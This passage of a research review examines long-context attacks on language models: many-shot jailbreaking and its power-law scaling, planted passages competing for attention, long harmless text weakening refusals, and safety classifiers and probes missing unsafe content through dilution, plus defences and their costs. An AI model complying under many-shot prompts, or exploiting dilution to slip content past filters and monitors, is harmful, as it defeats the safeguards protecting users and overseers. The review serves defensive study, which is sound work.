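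However, the difference could come from contextual entrainment, the boost that any word gets from appearing in the context, rather than from retrieval of the wrong event, since the last story never mentions an apple before the final sentence. Takmaz and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance and suggest that the two effects share a mechanism. A story that mentioned an apple without anyone eating or refusing it would help separate them.

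The researchers also switched off the 25 heads whose attention entropy differed most between the two incoherent stories. This changed surprisal in every version except the one without an earlier apple, and a second set of stories showed similar changes, so the heads do seem to use the earlier mention. But the researchers did not test random heads for comparison, and switching off these heads also affected the coherent stories, so the heads are not specific to the illusion.

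### What does not carry over

A person retrieves perhaps one or two items per word, while a transformer has many attention heads running at once. A distractor may get more attention than the right item in one head but less in the others, which would explain how attention can shift in correct sentences without affecting the output. It also means that an attacker doesn't need to redirect any particular head, as long as the planted text draws attention in enough of the others.

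A transformer also keeps each token's keys and values exactly as it first computed them, whereas in people activation fades and similar items may damage one another in storage. In a standard transformer, earlier text can damage the storage of later text by changing how the model encodes it, but later text can't alter what is already stored. This might be one reason models have more trouble with the last value in a list of updates than with the first.

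Limiting a transformer's memory does not reliably make it better at predicting human reading times. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small models with several limits on attention and compared them with six sets of reading times. Limits that depended on the content of the intervening words fitted best, but none was significantly better than ordinary attention. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction*, models with fading memory learned language better, but their surprisal predicted reading times less well.

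A transformer does the same calculations for a token whether its attention is concentrated or spread out, so it has no direct equivalent of a slowdown in human reading. Researchers have to use surprisal or entropy instead, which can miss part of the effect. In brain recordings from people processing Mandarin sentences, interference depended on how predictable the correct noun was, but Tung and Brennan found in *Transformer language models partly predict retrieval interference effects* that GPT-2 did not capture this.

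Finally, psychologists in these experiments typically vary one or two nouns and keep the sentences natural. An attacker can choose the wording, number and position of the distractors, and can try many versions on the model. An attack could therefore have a larger effect than the experiments found in people.

### Four predictions for long-context attacks

The parallel is still a useful source of predictions because some of them follow from the softmax even where models and people differ. All four predictions below are inferences that none of the reading experiments tests on attacks.

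A planted passage's similarity to the user's request should affect an attack's success more than the amount of neutral text does. This is an inference from the formula for attention shares, in which neutral text leaves the ratio of the planted passage's share to the trusted passage's share unchanged, while a closer match between the planted passage and the request raises it. Researchers could test the prediction by varying similarity and the amount of neutral text separately, while keeping the distances between the passages and the request fixed. The prediction is wrong if neutral text changes the attack's success rate as much as similarity does.

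**A partial match should be enough when nothing matches fully.** This is inferred from how people read ungrammatical sentences, where they often accept a noun that matches only one cue. If each matching cue adds 4.6 to a passage's attention score, a planted passage that matches one of two cues gets 1% of the attention when a trusted passage matches both, but 50% when the trusted passage also matches only one. Attacks should therefore work better on questions that the trusted text answers poorly. This prediction fails if they work equally well when the context contains a complete and trustworthy answer. A model that can decline to answer may be safer than this calculation implies, because its heads can direct attention to a sink instead of to either passage.

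**Distinctive cues should protect the target.** A cue that only one item matches gives that item an advantage over all the others. *Informativity enhances memory robustness against interference in sentence comprehension* (Xu and Futrell, 2025) reports a loosely related finding in people, that more informative material resists interference better. By inference, an attack should succeed less often if the request and the trusted passage share a feature that the planted passage lacks. The model must be able to use the feature, so researchers should first check that it helps the model find the trusted passage when there is no attack. If it does but gives no protection against planted text, the prediction is wrong.

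More items that share a cue should weaken each one. Suppose one trusted passage competes with k planted copies that have the same score. Each copy gets 1/(k + 1) of the attention. Together the copies get k/(k + 1), which is 0.50 for one copy, 0.80 for four and 0.91 for ten. The ratio of planted to trusted attention is k, so its logarithm rises by 0.69 with the second copy but by only 0.11 with the tenth. If success follows attention, this implies that each new copy or example should add less to the log-odds of success than the one before. The prediction is wrong if each new example adds as much as the last, or more. This could happen in many-shot jailbreaking, because function-vector heads carry a summary of what the examples have in common, and examples that agree may reinforce one another instead of competing.

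## Why do more examples make many-shot jailbreaking stronger?

One made-up exchange in which an assistant complies with a harmful request rarely changes how a well-trained model answers the next request, but a few hundred can. Anil and colleagues showed this in 2024 by attacking Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B with up to 256 examples in a single prompt.

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" examined three kinds of bad behaviour: helping with dangerous requests, giving yes-or-no answers typical of a malign personality, and insulting a user who had asked something harmless. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. About 128 examples were enough to make the models adopt the malign personality. For dangerous requests, the rate of harmful responses was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

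Counting harmful responses is a crude measure, because an attack that succeeds once in a million tries looks the same as one that never succeeds. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on harmful answers they had written in advance. This can show an attack getting stronger long before it produces any harmful responses.

### The power law

The average loss followed a simple formula:

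loss on the harmful answer = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, the constant C sets how high the loss starts, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as n grows. K is the loss that would remain after infinitely many examples.

The effect of each number is easiest to see with invented values. Suppose K is 0 and the harmful answer is a single word, so that its probability is exp(−loss):

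| Examples | Probability with C = 4, α = 0.5 | Probability with C = 8, α = 0.5 | Probability with C = 4, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 256 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Doubling the constant makes a single example about 55 times less effective, which would look like a great success in an ordinary safety test. But the attacker only needs four times as many examples to make up for it. The probability reaches 0.61 at 64 examples with the lower constant and at 256 with the higher one. In general, the number of examples needed to reach a given loss is:

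n = (C / loss)^(1/α)

With an exponent of 0.5, multiplying the constant by some factor multiplies the number of examples the attacker needs by the square of that factor. With an exponent of 0.1, reaching a probability of 0.61 would take 8¹⁰ examples, or about a billion, even at the lower constant. A high floor, K, would be an even better defense. If K were 2, no number of examples could raise the probability above 0.14.

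The power law is consistent with one softmax-based prediction that each new example should add less to the log-odds of success than the one before. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. But most explanations of the attack predict diminishing returns of some kind, so this is weak evidence for competition over attention in particular.

Anil and colleagues also tested harmless tasks. As they gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 more examples from six sets of questions on logic, trivia and common sense, its loss on the right answers also fell as a power law. They take this as some evidence that the attack uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If so, blocking those mechanisms would also stop the model from learning useful tasks from examples.

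### Why safety training only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues tracked the constant and the exponent through two stages of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which it gets rewards for them. Both stages raised the constant, but neither lowered the exponent or noticeably moved the floor. The trained models were therefore much safer when the prompt contained few or no examples, but each further example still helped the attacker.

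Training on the attack itself had the same result. The researchers fine-tuned a model to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, then tested it with up to 30. The constant rose again, and the exponent stayed about the same. A similar experiment with reinforcement learning also did not lower the exponent.

A higher constant could be enough to protect a model with a short context, which has no room for the extra examples. But Anil and colleagues point out that the longest contexts grew from around 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023. With an exponent of 0.5, that 2,500-fold increase offsets a 50-fold increase in the constant. An attacker can also combine the examples with another kind of jailbreak, which reduced the number of examples needed in some of the paper's tests.

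### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples. This is worrying because it suggests that models become easier to attack as they get better at learning from context.

The evidence is mixed, though. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues found that a single exponent fitted models of every size on two harmless tests, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and that only the floor varied with size. That version of the law did not fit the answers to questions about psychopathy.

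Comparisons between model families also depend on how each company trains its models. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a standard set of harmful requests, the attack worked up to 63.5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B but about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### When there is no answer to copy

The power law describes how the attack grows but not what causes the growth. Researchers have proposed several causes, which differ in what they imply for a new question whose answer appears nowhere in the context:

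| Explanation | What grows with more examples | What should happen with a new question |
|---|---|---|
| Copying by induction heads | The number of passages to copy from | The model can copy shared wording, such as how answers begin, but not the answer |
| Task inference by function-vector heads | The accuracy and influence of a summary of the task | The model applies the task to the new question |
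| Bayesian updating | The evidence that this assistant complies | The model complies if the new question seems to be of the same kind |
| Implicit fine-tuning | The size of a temporary change in the model | The model acts as if someone had trained it on the examples |

Copying a complete answer from the prompt can't be the main mechanism, because an attacker who already had the answer wouldn't need to ask for it. Copying might still affect how the response begins, because hundreds of compliant openings in the context could make the model less likely to open with a refusal.

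Anil and colleagues found that examples about discrimination alone did not make the model comply with requests about deception, but a mixture of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. The first result counts against the simple explanation that only a compliant opening matters, because the discrimination examples should then have worked too. Induction heads could still explain both results, since some of them match on meaning and a mixture is more likely to include something close to the new request.

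Task inference explains the result more directly. When all the examples are about discrimination, the task the model infers may include that topic as well as compliance, whereas examples on varied topics have only compliance in common.

The personality questions provide further evidence against simple copying. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) used a set of statements in which the malign answer was "yes" to half and "no" to the other half. A model that repeated the most common answer would give the malign answer only half the time. With up to 128 examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave the malign answer almost every time, so it must have related the answers to the statements in some way.

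In *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning*, Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues (2024) ran a toy experiment that used numbers instead of words. They trained a transformer with 1.2 million parameters to predict points on a curve from other points on it, then fine-tuned it never to predict a value above a certain limit, as a stand-in for refusal. When the context contained points above the limit, the model began to exceed it again, and did so more often as the number of these points grew. The answer was a new number each time, so the model could not have copied it.

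This shows that examples can undo a trained restriction without verbatim copying, at least in a tiny model. It is weaker evidence about why more examples help, because additional points also give the model more information about the curve. Part of the increase may therefore come from better predictions of the curve rather than a weaker restriction.

Yin and Steinhardt's ablations in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* also support task inference. The answers to their test questions did not appear in the prompts, and accuracy still depended mainly on function-vector heads. But none of those tests involved a jailbreak. A direct test would be to switch off each type of head during an attack and measure how the constant and the exponent change.

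### Why a summary might improve with more examples

Anil and colleagues show mathematically how a summary could produce a power law. In their simplified model, one head attends equally to the last token of every example and passes the average of those tokens' values to the new question. Later layers use only this average.

Each example's value differs from the mean over all possible examples. As the number of examples, n, grows, these differences cancel out, and the variance of the average falls as 1/n. The probability of success then approaches its limit at the same rate, a power law with an exponent of 1. It can approach the limit from below or above, depending on how the later layers respond to noise, so averaging alone doesn't guarantee that more examples help.

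The softmax offers another route to the same exponent. The head also gives some attention to the start-of-text marker. If the marker has as much weight as c examples, then:

share of attention on the examples = n / (n + c)

This share always rises with n, and the gap between it and 1 shrinks roughly as 1/n once n is large. The same formula would apply to any fixed text that competes with the examples, including the developer's instructions.

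Neither mechanism can be the whole explanation, because both give an exponent of 1 for every model, while the measured exponent varied with model size. Anil and colleagues left experiments on these mechanisms to future work.

### Bayesian updating

Another way to explain the growth is to treat each example as evidence. Suppose the model gives some probability to the hypothesis that it is continuing a conversation with an assistant that complies with everything. Each compliant reply fits that hypothesis better than the hypothesis of a normal assistant. If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

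odds after n examples = prior odds × Rⁿ

R is how many times more probable an example is if the assistant complies with everything than if it doesn't. With invented prior odds of 1 to 1,000 that it does, and an R of 1.1, the odds become even after about 72 examples. If safety training makes the prior odds a thousand times lower, at 1 to 1,000,000, the attack needs only twice as many examples, about 145.

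In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a formula for the probability of the next answer. They fitted it to results from seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on reasoning, personality and jailbreaking tests. They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In the fitted formula, the tuned version had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but after enough examples the harmful hypothesis had nearly all the probability in both versions. This matches the finding that training raises the constant without changing the exponent.

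However, the fit doesn't show that models follow Bayes' rule, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well, as Arora and colleagues accept. On the seven tuned models, the average error, as a fraction of the mean probability, was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.168 for the power law, and 0.164 and 0.160 for two other curves. On artificial data, though, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest of the curve from the first 5% more accurately than the others did.

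The experiments on artificial data also suggest that training can damage a model's knowledge as well as lower the prior. Arora and colleagues trained small models on sequences from five known sources, then fine-tuned them on only one. A little fine-tuning mostly changed the priors, so examples in the prompt could still get the models to predict sequences from the other four. More fine-tuning also damaged the models' knowledge of those four, though larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Perhaps safety training leaves the exponent unchanged because there is too little of it compared with the original training.

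There is also a problem with the simple version of Bayes' rule. It multiplies the odds by the same factor each time, so every example should add the same amount to the log-odds. In practice, later examples add less. Bigelow and colleagues therefore discount the evidence:

log-odds of the target behaviour = b + γN^q + am

N is the number of examples, b is the starting log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and q is a number below 1 that produces the discount. The last term covers steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations to push it towards a behaviour. In that term, m is the strength of the push and a is how much the model responds to it.

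They fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B's answers for five personalities, three of them harmful. On held-out settings, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the target answer more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

Without steering, that crossover comes at (−b/γ)^(1/q) examples. If q is 0.5, doubling the distance the log-odds have to cover quadruples the number of examples needed. So a one-off change delays the attack under the discounted formula, as it does under the power law, and the delay is longer than under the undiscounted rule.

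The steering results are stronger evidence than curve fitting because they come from an intervention. Within a moderate range, steering shifted the log-odds by about the same amount however many examples were in the context. Steering towards the harmful personality therefore reduced the number of examples needed for the same effect, and steering away from it increased that number. In this range, examples and direct changes to the activations seem to add to the same quantity.

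Still, the discount was added to fit the data, and Bayes' rule doesn't explain its size. One plausible reason for the discount is that the examples are not independent, so after a hundred compliant answers, another similar one adds little information. The formula also covers only a choice between two options, such as "yes" and "no", and Bigelow and colleagues tested it on models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

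Bayesian updating describes how the model's predictions change with the evidence, and function-vector heads might be part of the mechanism that produces this change, so the two explanations don't directly compete.

### Implicit fine-tuning and the drifting query

Chen and colleagues propose that harmful examples act like temporary harmful training. They build on theory in which each token of context has the same effect on a transformer's computation as a small change to the weights of a feedforward block, although the weights don't actually change.

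Their main evidence is a drift in the model's activations. They took the residual stream at the last token of a fixed harmful query and placed it on a two-dimensional map made from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. After one harmful example, the query was in the harmful region, where models usually refuse. After 2, 4 and 8 examples, it moved steadily closer to the harmless region, and after 16 it was inside it. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both showed this drift.

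The drift is a useful observation, but it doesn't favour implicit fine-tuning over the other explanations, because if a model stops refusing a query, its activations must have changed, whatever the cause. Chen and colleagues report no matching test with harmless examples, which might also move the query. They call the drift nearly linear but give no distances, so it isn't clear whether the query moves by the same amount with each added example or with each doubling of the number of examples.

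Their formula has a more basic problem. It gives the shift in the query's activations as:

shift ≈ −(η/N) × (sum of the effects of the N examples)

Here η is a step size. Dividing a sum by N gives an average, and an average doesn't grow just because it includes more items. If every example pushes the query by one unit in the same direction, 16 examples have a total effect of 16 units but an average effect of one unit, the same as a single example. The formula as written therefore doesn't predict the drift. The researchers' formula for ordinary fine-tuning adds up the effects without dividing by N, so the two formulas are equivalent only if the step size grows with N.

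The shift could also grow because the average becomes less noisy with more examples, as in Anil and colleagues' toy model, or because the examples take attention from the rest of the context. If the other text has as much weight as 20 examples, the examples' combined share of attention is 0.05 with one example, 0.44 with 16 and 0.93 with 256. The softmax would then produce a steady drift even if the process did not resemble training.

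The derivation also assumes a training step rather than proving that the model takes one. It defines the new activations as those that would follow such a step, then approximates them. Testing whether a transformer behaves this way when it processes harmful examples would require comparing it with a model actually fine-tuned on the same examples.

### One refusal against hundreds of examples

Chen and colleagues used their theory to design a defence called SafeEnd. It adds one fixed exchange after the user's query, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They argue that this acts as a training step in the opposite direction. The table shows how often the many-shot attack succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

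| Model | No defence | With SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The paper labels these as results with 32 examples, but elsewhere it reports Llama's rate as 63.5% with 64 examples, and Qwen's as 22.0% with 32 and 39.5% with 256. The undefended figures for these two models may therefore be their worst results across several lengths. The defence stayed effective up to 256 examples, with attack success rates of no more than 4.2% on the four models in that test.

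The defence appears to work, but Chen and colleagues' explanation can't be right as stated. They say the refusal moves the query's activations back to the harmful region. However, the refusal comes after the query, and later text can't change earlier tokens' activations in a standard transformer.

The refusal can change the residual stream at later tokens, including the last one before the model starts its answer. At that last token, attention heads can draw on the query, the harmful examples and the refusal. The refused request might resemble the query more closely than most of the attacker's examples do, and a head could then copy the refusal that follows it. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why the defence doesn't affect answers to ordinary questions, which don't resemble the refused request.

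The refusal's position also mattered. Llama's attack success rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the context, 42.5% with it in the middle of the attack and 4.2% with it at the end. A plain average of training effects and the simple form of Bayes' rule would both give the same result in any order. One refusal would also have very little weight in an average over 257 examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that a refusal has an unusually strong effect on a safety-trained model. That could be true, but it wouldn't explain why the same refusal had so little effect at the start.

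The success rate has a weakness too. An automatic classifier judged whether each response was harmful, so a model that responded to the added exchange and ignored the query would count as safe. This is probably rare with ordinary prompts, because scores on harmless tasks barely changed, but it could happen more often under attack.

### Other defences and their costs

Position may also explain an earlier result. Anil and colleagues tested two defenses that changed the prompt before it reached Claude 2.0. Putting 20 refused requests before an attack with 205 examples lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%. Putting warnings before the attack and after the final question lowered it to 2%. The researchers did not test the two warnings separately, but the final one may account for most of the drop. They also did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful, for example by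 making it refuse harmless requests.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) lowered the exponent, which the earlier training had failed to do, by combining two methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Input cleaning removes the real role markers from a user's text, so the attacker has to invent labels for the made-up assistant. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to respond properly at the end of an attack, whether the attack uses real or invented markers.

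Cleaning alone stopped nearly all harmful answers on three sets of dangerous requests but worked less well against insults. With 48 examples, two judge models rated 3% to 4% of the original model's responses to the insult attack as appropriate. Cleaning raised this to 27% to 46%, and adding fine-tuning raised it to 98% or 99%.

Cleaning may be less effective on more capable models. Anil and colleagues found that a model's activations for invented labels grew more similar to those for the real user and assistant markers as the conversation went on. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect their small model was bad at working out what unfamiliar labels meant.

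Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success with the exponent to the invented labels in their training data. Length is another possible reason. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to 10 examples and tested with up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 65 examples and tested with up to 48, so their model was never tested on attacks longer than those it trained on. On one set of dangerous requests, the loss still fell slowly as examples were added, and they estimated that the attack would start to work at about 256 examples, which would take up four times the model's context length.

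Their results weaken the worry that blocking the attack means blocking in-context learning. After fine-tuning, the model was just as good at learning a new task, labeling ones and zeros as odd or even, from up to 64 examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests. In long, ordinary conversations, however, the judge models preferred the original model's responses, apparently because of a change in style.

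| Defence | Attack success before | Attack success after | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused requests at the start (Claude 2.0) | 61% | 54% | not measured |
| Warnings at the start and end (Claude 2.0) | 61% | 2% | not measured |
| One refused request at the end (Llama-3.1-8B) | 63.5% | 4.2% | at most 0.5 points on seven tests; refusals of harmless requests up from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test |
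| Fine-tuning and input cleaning (Llama-3.1-8B, insults) | 96% to 97% | 1% to 2% | in long ordinary chats, judges preferred the original 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model 18% to 22% |

The rows come from different attacks and judges, so they can't be used to rank the defences. None of these tests involved an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it. An attacker who knew about SafeEnd, for instance, might add text that tells the model how to treat whatever comes after the query.

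Companies have since reported progress against jailbreaks in general. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also said in its safety overview for the model that the improvement extends to longer interactions. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. Its Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic noted that it was slightly more susceptible to prefills, in which someone else writes the start of the model's reply.

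These results are not specific to many-shot attacks, so they can't show whether the exponent has fallen. A single success rate couldn't show that either, because a higher constant or a lower exponent could produce the same rate at a given length. To tell them apart, a developer would have to report the loss on harmful answers for several different numbers of examples, up to the longest context the model accepts.

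## Does long harmless text weaken refusals and safety filters?

Many-shot jailbreaking gives a model hundreds of harmful examples to imitate. If models also refuse less after long text with no harmful examples, imitation can't fully explain long-context attacks.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that length matters more than content. In their main experiments, they gave six Llama and Qwen models 50 harmful requests in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. They put question-and-answer pairs before each request and varied the pairs' number, topic and harmfulness. In other tests, they replaced the pairs with essays or meaningless Latin-like text. They also compared an ordinary opening instruction with two hostile ones written to switch off the model's safety rules.

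The number of examples mattered little when the total length stayed the same. At 128,000 tokens, with a hostile instruction, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 88% of requests after 128 long examples and 80% after 2,048 short ones. Mixing topics gave no consistent advantage, unlike in Anil and colleagues' tests.

The type of text mattered a great deal, however. These are the compliance rates at about 128,000 tokens with the same hostile instruction:

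| Text before the request | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 85% | 87% | 0% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 33% | 71% | 2% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 76% | 10% | 4% |
| Essays | 15% | 68% | 0% |
| Meaningless text | 95% | 18% | 5% |

Length does not seem to be the main cause. If it were, the figures within each column should be similar, but for Llama-3.1-70B they range from 15% to 95%. Compliance also did not rise steadily with length. A single harmless question and answer, about 250 tokens long, raised this model's compliance from 3% to 83%, but with 256 of them, compliance fell to zero.

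Kim and colleagues also used a hostile instruction in every test of harmless text. The results may therefore show only that some text makes a model more likely to follow a hostile instruction, not that it weakens refusals in general. With the ordinary instruction, they tested only harmful examples, and compliance was at most 10% until the examples nearly filled the context, when it jumped to 92% in Qwen2.5-7B and 78% in Llama-3.1-70B.

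Copying can't explain why essays sometimes helped the attack, because essays contain no harmful answers to copy. In harmless questions and answers, though, the assistant always answers, and a model could continue that pattern.

### Refusals without a hostile instruction

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) ran a control test that addresses the question more directly. They placed one explicit harmful request among passages from old books and gave the text to 15 models. Averaged over 100 requests, the models responded safely 100% of the time without the books, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Six models still scored 100% at 64,000 tokens, while Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

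Some of the safe responses may have come from models that overlooked the harmful request, and this test doesn't distinguish those responses from refusals. When the researchers hid harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b carried out 95% of them without the books but only 75% with 64,000 tokens of book text.

Other results are less reassuring. *LongSafety* (2025) tested 16 models on tasks averaging 5,424 words, and most gave safe responses less than 55% of the time, although a low score on long tasks doesn't show that length caused it. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that harmless text can make reasoning models less likely to refuse, reduce their attention to the harmful request, and weaken an internal signal that leads to refusal.

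For agents, adding long harmless text can raise or lower refusal rates, depending on the model. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and placed as many as 200,000 random tokens after the task. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to about 40% according to its main text. GPT-5 kept refusing nearly everything, and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little until its context was almost full.

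These refusal rates are a poor measure of safety. Grok 4 Fast refused less in long contexts, but by 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the new refusals.

Agents also sometimes refused a task only after they had used at least one tool, for example to run a search. These delayed refusals were a small proportion of all refusals, but their share rose as the context grew, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Developers who count only final refusals would miss any harm done in the earlier steps.

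### Filters that miss unsafe passages

Many companies also run a safety classifier, a separate model that labels a user's prompt or the assistant's response as safe or unsafe. Long text could cause the classifier to miss an unsafe passage even if the main model would have refused.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, asked three small open models to pick out the harmful sentences from a numbered list. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total. As the list grew, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences and wrongly flagged more harmless ones. They still estimated the number of harmful sentences roughly correctly, so their errors were mainly in identifying which sentences were harmful.

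In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 safety classifiers, counting strict and loose settings separately. They placed unsafe prompts and responses in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Recall, the proportion of unsafe passages that a classifier flags, fell by an average of 50 percentage points. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B dropped only from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard-7B dropped from 86% to 0.1%. Recall also fell for six of the classifiers when the added text was conversation, code or Chinese.

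To separate dilution from length, the researchers also filled the whole text with copies of the unsafe passage:

| Text | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| One unsafe passage in Wikipedia text | 76% | 25% |
| Copies of the unsafe passage only | 85% | 68% |

Most of the loss therefore seems to come from dilution. But the test may understate the effect of length, because a classifier has many chances to detect a passage that fills the whole text.

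### The heads that read the unsafe passage

Chen and colleagues examined attention in six of the classifiers at the last input token, which the model uses to predict its label. Between the shortest and longest texts, the unsafe passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. This was much less than the 128-fold increase in text length, so the classifiers were still picking out the passage to some extent. The logit for "unsafe" also fell relative to the logit for "safe". Attention, logits and recall remained correlated after the researchers controlled for length.

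The top 5% of attention heads accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention on the unsafe passage, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues call heads "guard-specialized retrieval heads" if they consistently give each token of the unsafe passage more attention than each token of the surrounding text. Most of these heads are a little past the middle of the network. Safety training seems to have strengthened existing heads rather than created new ones, since the heads rank in a similar order in the models from which the classifiers were built.

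The researchers then multiplied these heads' attention to the unsafe passage by 2, 4 and 8, which raised recall by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points respectively. The same change to random heads had almost no effect. The selected heads therefore contribute to detection, but boosting them helped much less than hiding all the surrounding text from the classifier, which raised recall from 48% to 70%. The boost changed only the last token's attention in those heads, so it could not repair losses in other heads or at earlier tokens.

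Classifiers may correctly label some long texts unsafe without detecting the unsafe passage. When researchers hid that passage and left only harmless text visible, the classifiers still labelled 24% of the texts unsafe.

### Two repairs without retraining

One repair cuts the text into segments of 64 to 512 words, checks each segment separately and flags the whole text if any segment is unsafe. The other sharpens attention in the specialized heads, without having to know where the unsafe passage is. In both cases, the system chooses its settings according to the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a response. The averages for six classifiers were:

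| Measure | No repair | Segments | Sharpened heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passages in Wikipedia text (F1) | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Many-shot jailbreaks flagged | 73.6% | 100% | 79.8% |
| Harmful requests in harmless text flagged | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Long responses, first test (F1) | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Long responses, second test (F1) | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| Safe texts wrongly flagged, Wikipedia test | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
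| Text processed at 32,768 words | 1 | 2.9 times | 1.8 times |

F1 combines recall with precision, the proportion of flagged texts that are unsafe. Across the five tests, segments raised F1 by an average of 21.8 points and sharpening raised it by 12.6. The weakest classifiers gained most. Segments improved the two NemotronGuard models by 40 points each but did not help PolyGuard, which was already good at classifying long text.

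Checking text in segments caused many more false alarms because each segment is another chance to make a mistake. With 64-word segments, the classifiers wrongly flagged 22% of safe 256-word texts and 75% of safe 32,768-word texts, which each require 512 checks. The perfect score on many-shot jailbreaks is also easier to achieve than it looks, since any harmful example in the prompt can trigger the flag. That test contained no safe prompts, so it could not measure false alarms.

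In the experiments with hard distractors, sharpening only the attention heads that already favour the right passage worked better for Llama-3.1-8B than sharpening every head.

Without a repair, one classifier, YuFeng-XGuard, flagged only 11% of the many-shot jailbreaks. In 88% of cases it gave no valid verdict because the examples in the prompt had diverted it from its task. A filter built from a language model can therefore be vulnerable to the same in-context learning it is supposed to guard against.

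Google DeepMind found a similar problem with probes, which are small classifiers that detect misuse from a model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Many probes average their scores over all the tokens. If 20 tokens score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 1 in a text of 100 tokens but 0.01 in a text of 10,000. The highest score is 5 in both, so the researchers designed probes that use the maximum instead. These did better on long inputs, and the work informed the probes Google now uses with Gemini.

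### Dilution, distance or training?

Diluted attention to the harmful passage is the best-supported explanation for why classifiers miss more harmful content in long text. Adding harmless text lowers both attention to the passage and recall, and checking the text in smaller pieces restores much of the recall. But boosting the specialized heads has only a modest effect, so attention at the last token can't account for the whole loss. Dilution alone also doesn't explain why some agents refused more in long contexts and others less.

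A second possibility is that long text puts too much distance between the model's answer and its safety instructions, which usually come first. This would fit the finding that a refusal or warning works better near the end of a many-shot attack than at the start. In *LongGuard*, however, attention to the classifier's instructions and other fixed text fell only slightly in most models, far less than attention to the unsafe passage. Hadeliya and colleagues found that agents' performance on harmful tasks fell more slowly when the padding came between the instructions and the task than when it came after the task. Distance from the task therefore seems to matter more than distance from the instructions, although this result concerns performance, not refusals. A direct test would move the safety instructions while leaving the request and the other text in place.

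The third explanation is that models get too little safety training on long inputs. This would account for the large differences between models, since companies train them differently. A separate project, also called *LongSafety* (2024), found that fine-tuning open models on long-context safety data made them match or beat commercial models on its own benchmark. Cost may be one reason developers do too little of this training. Kramár and colleagues report that training probes on long inputs to reach similar results costs more than ten times as much.

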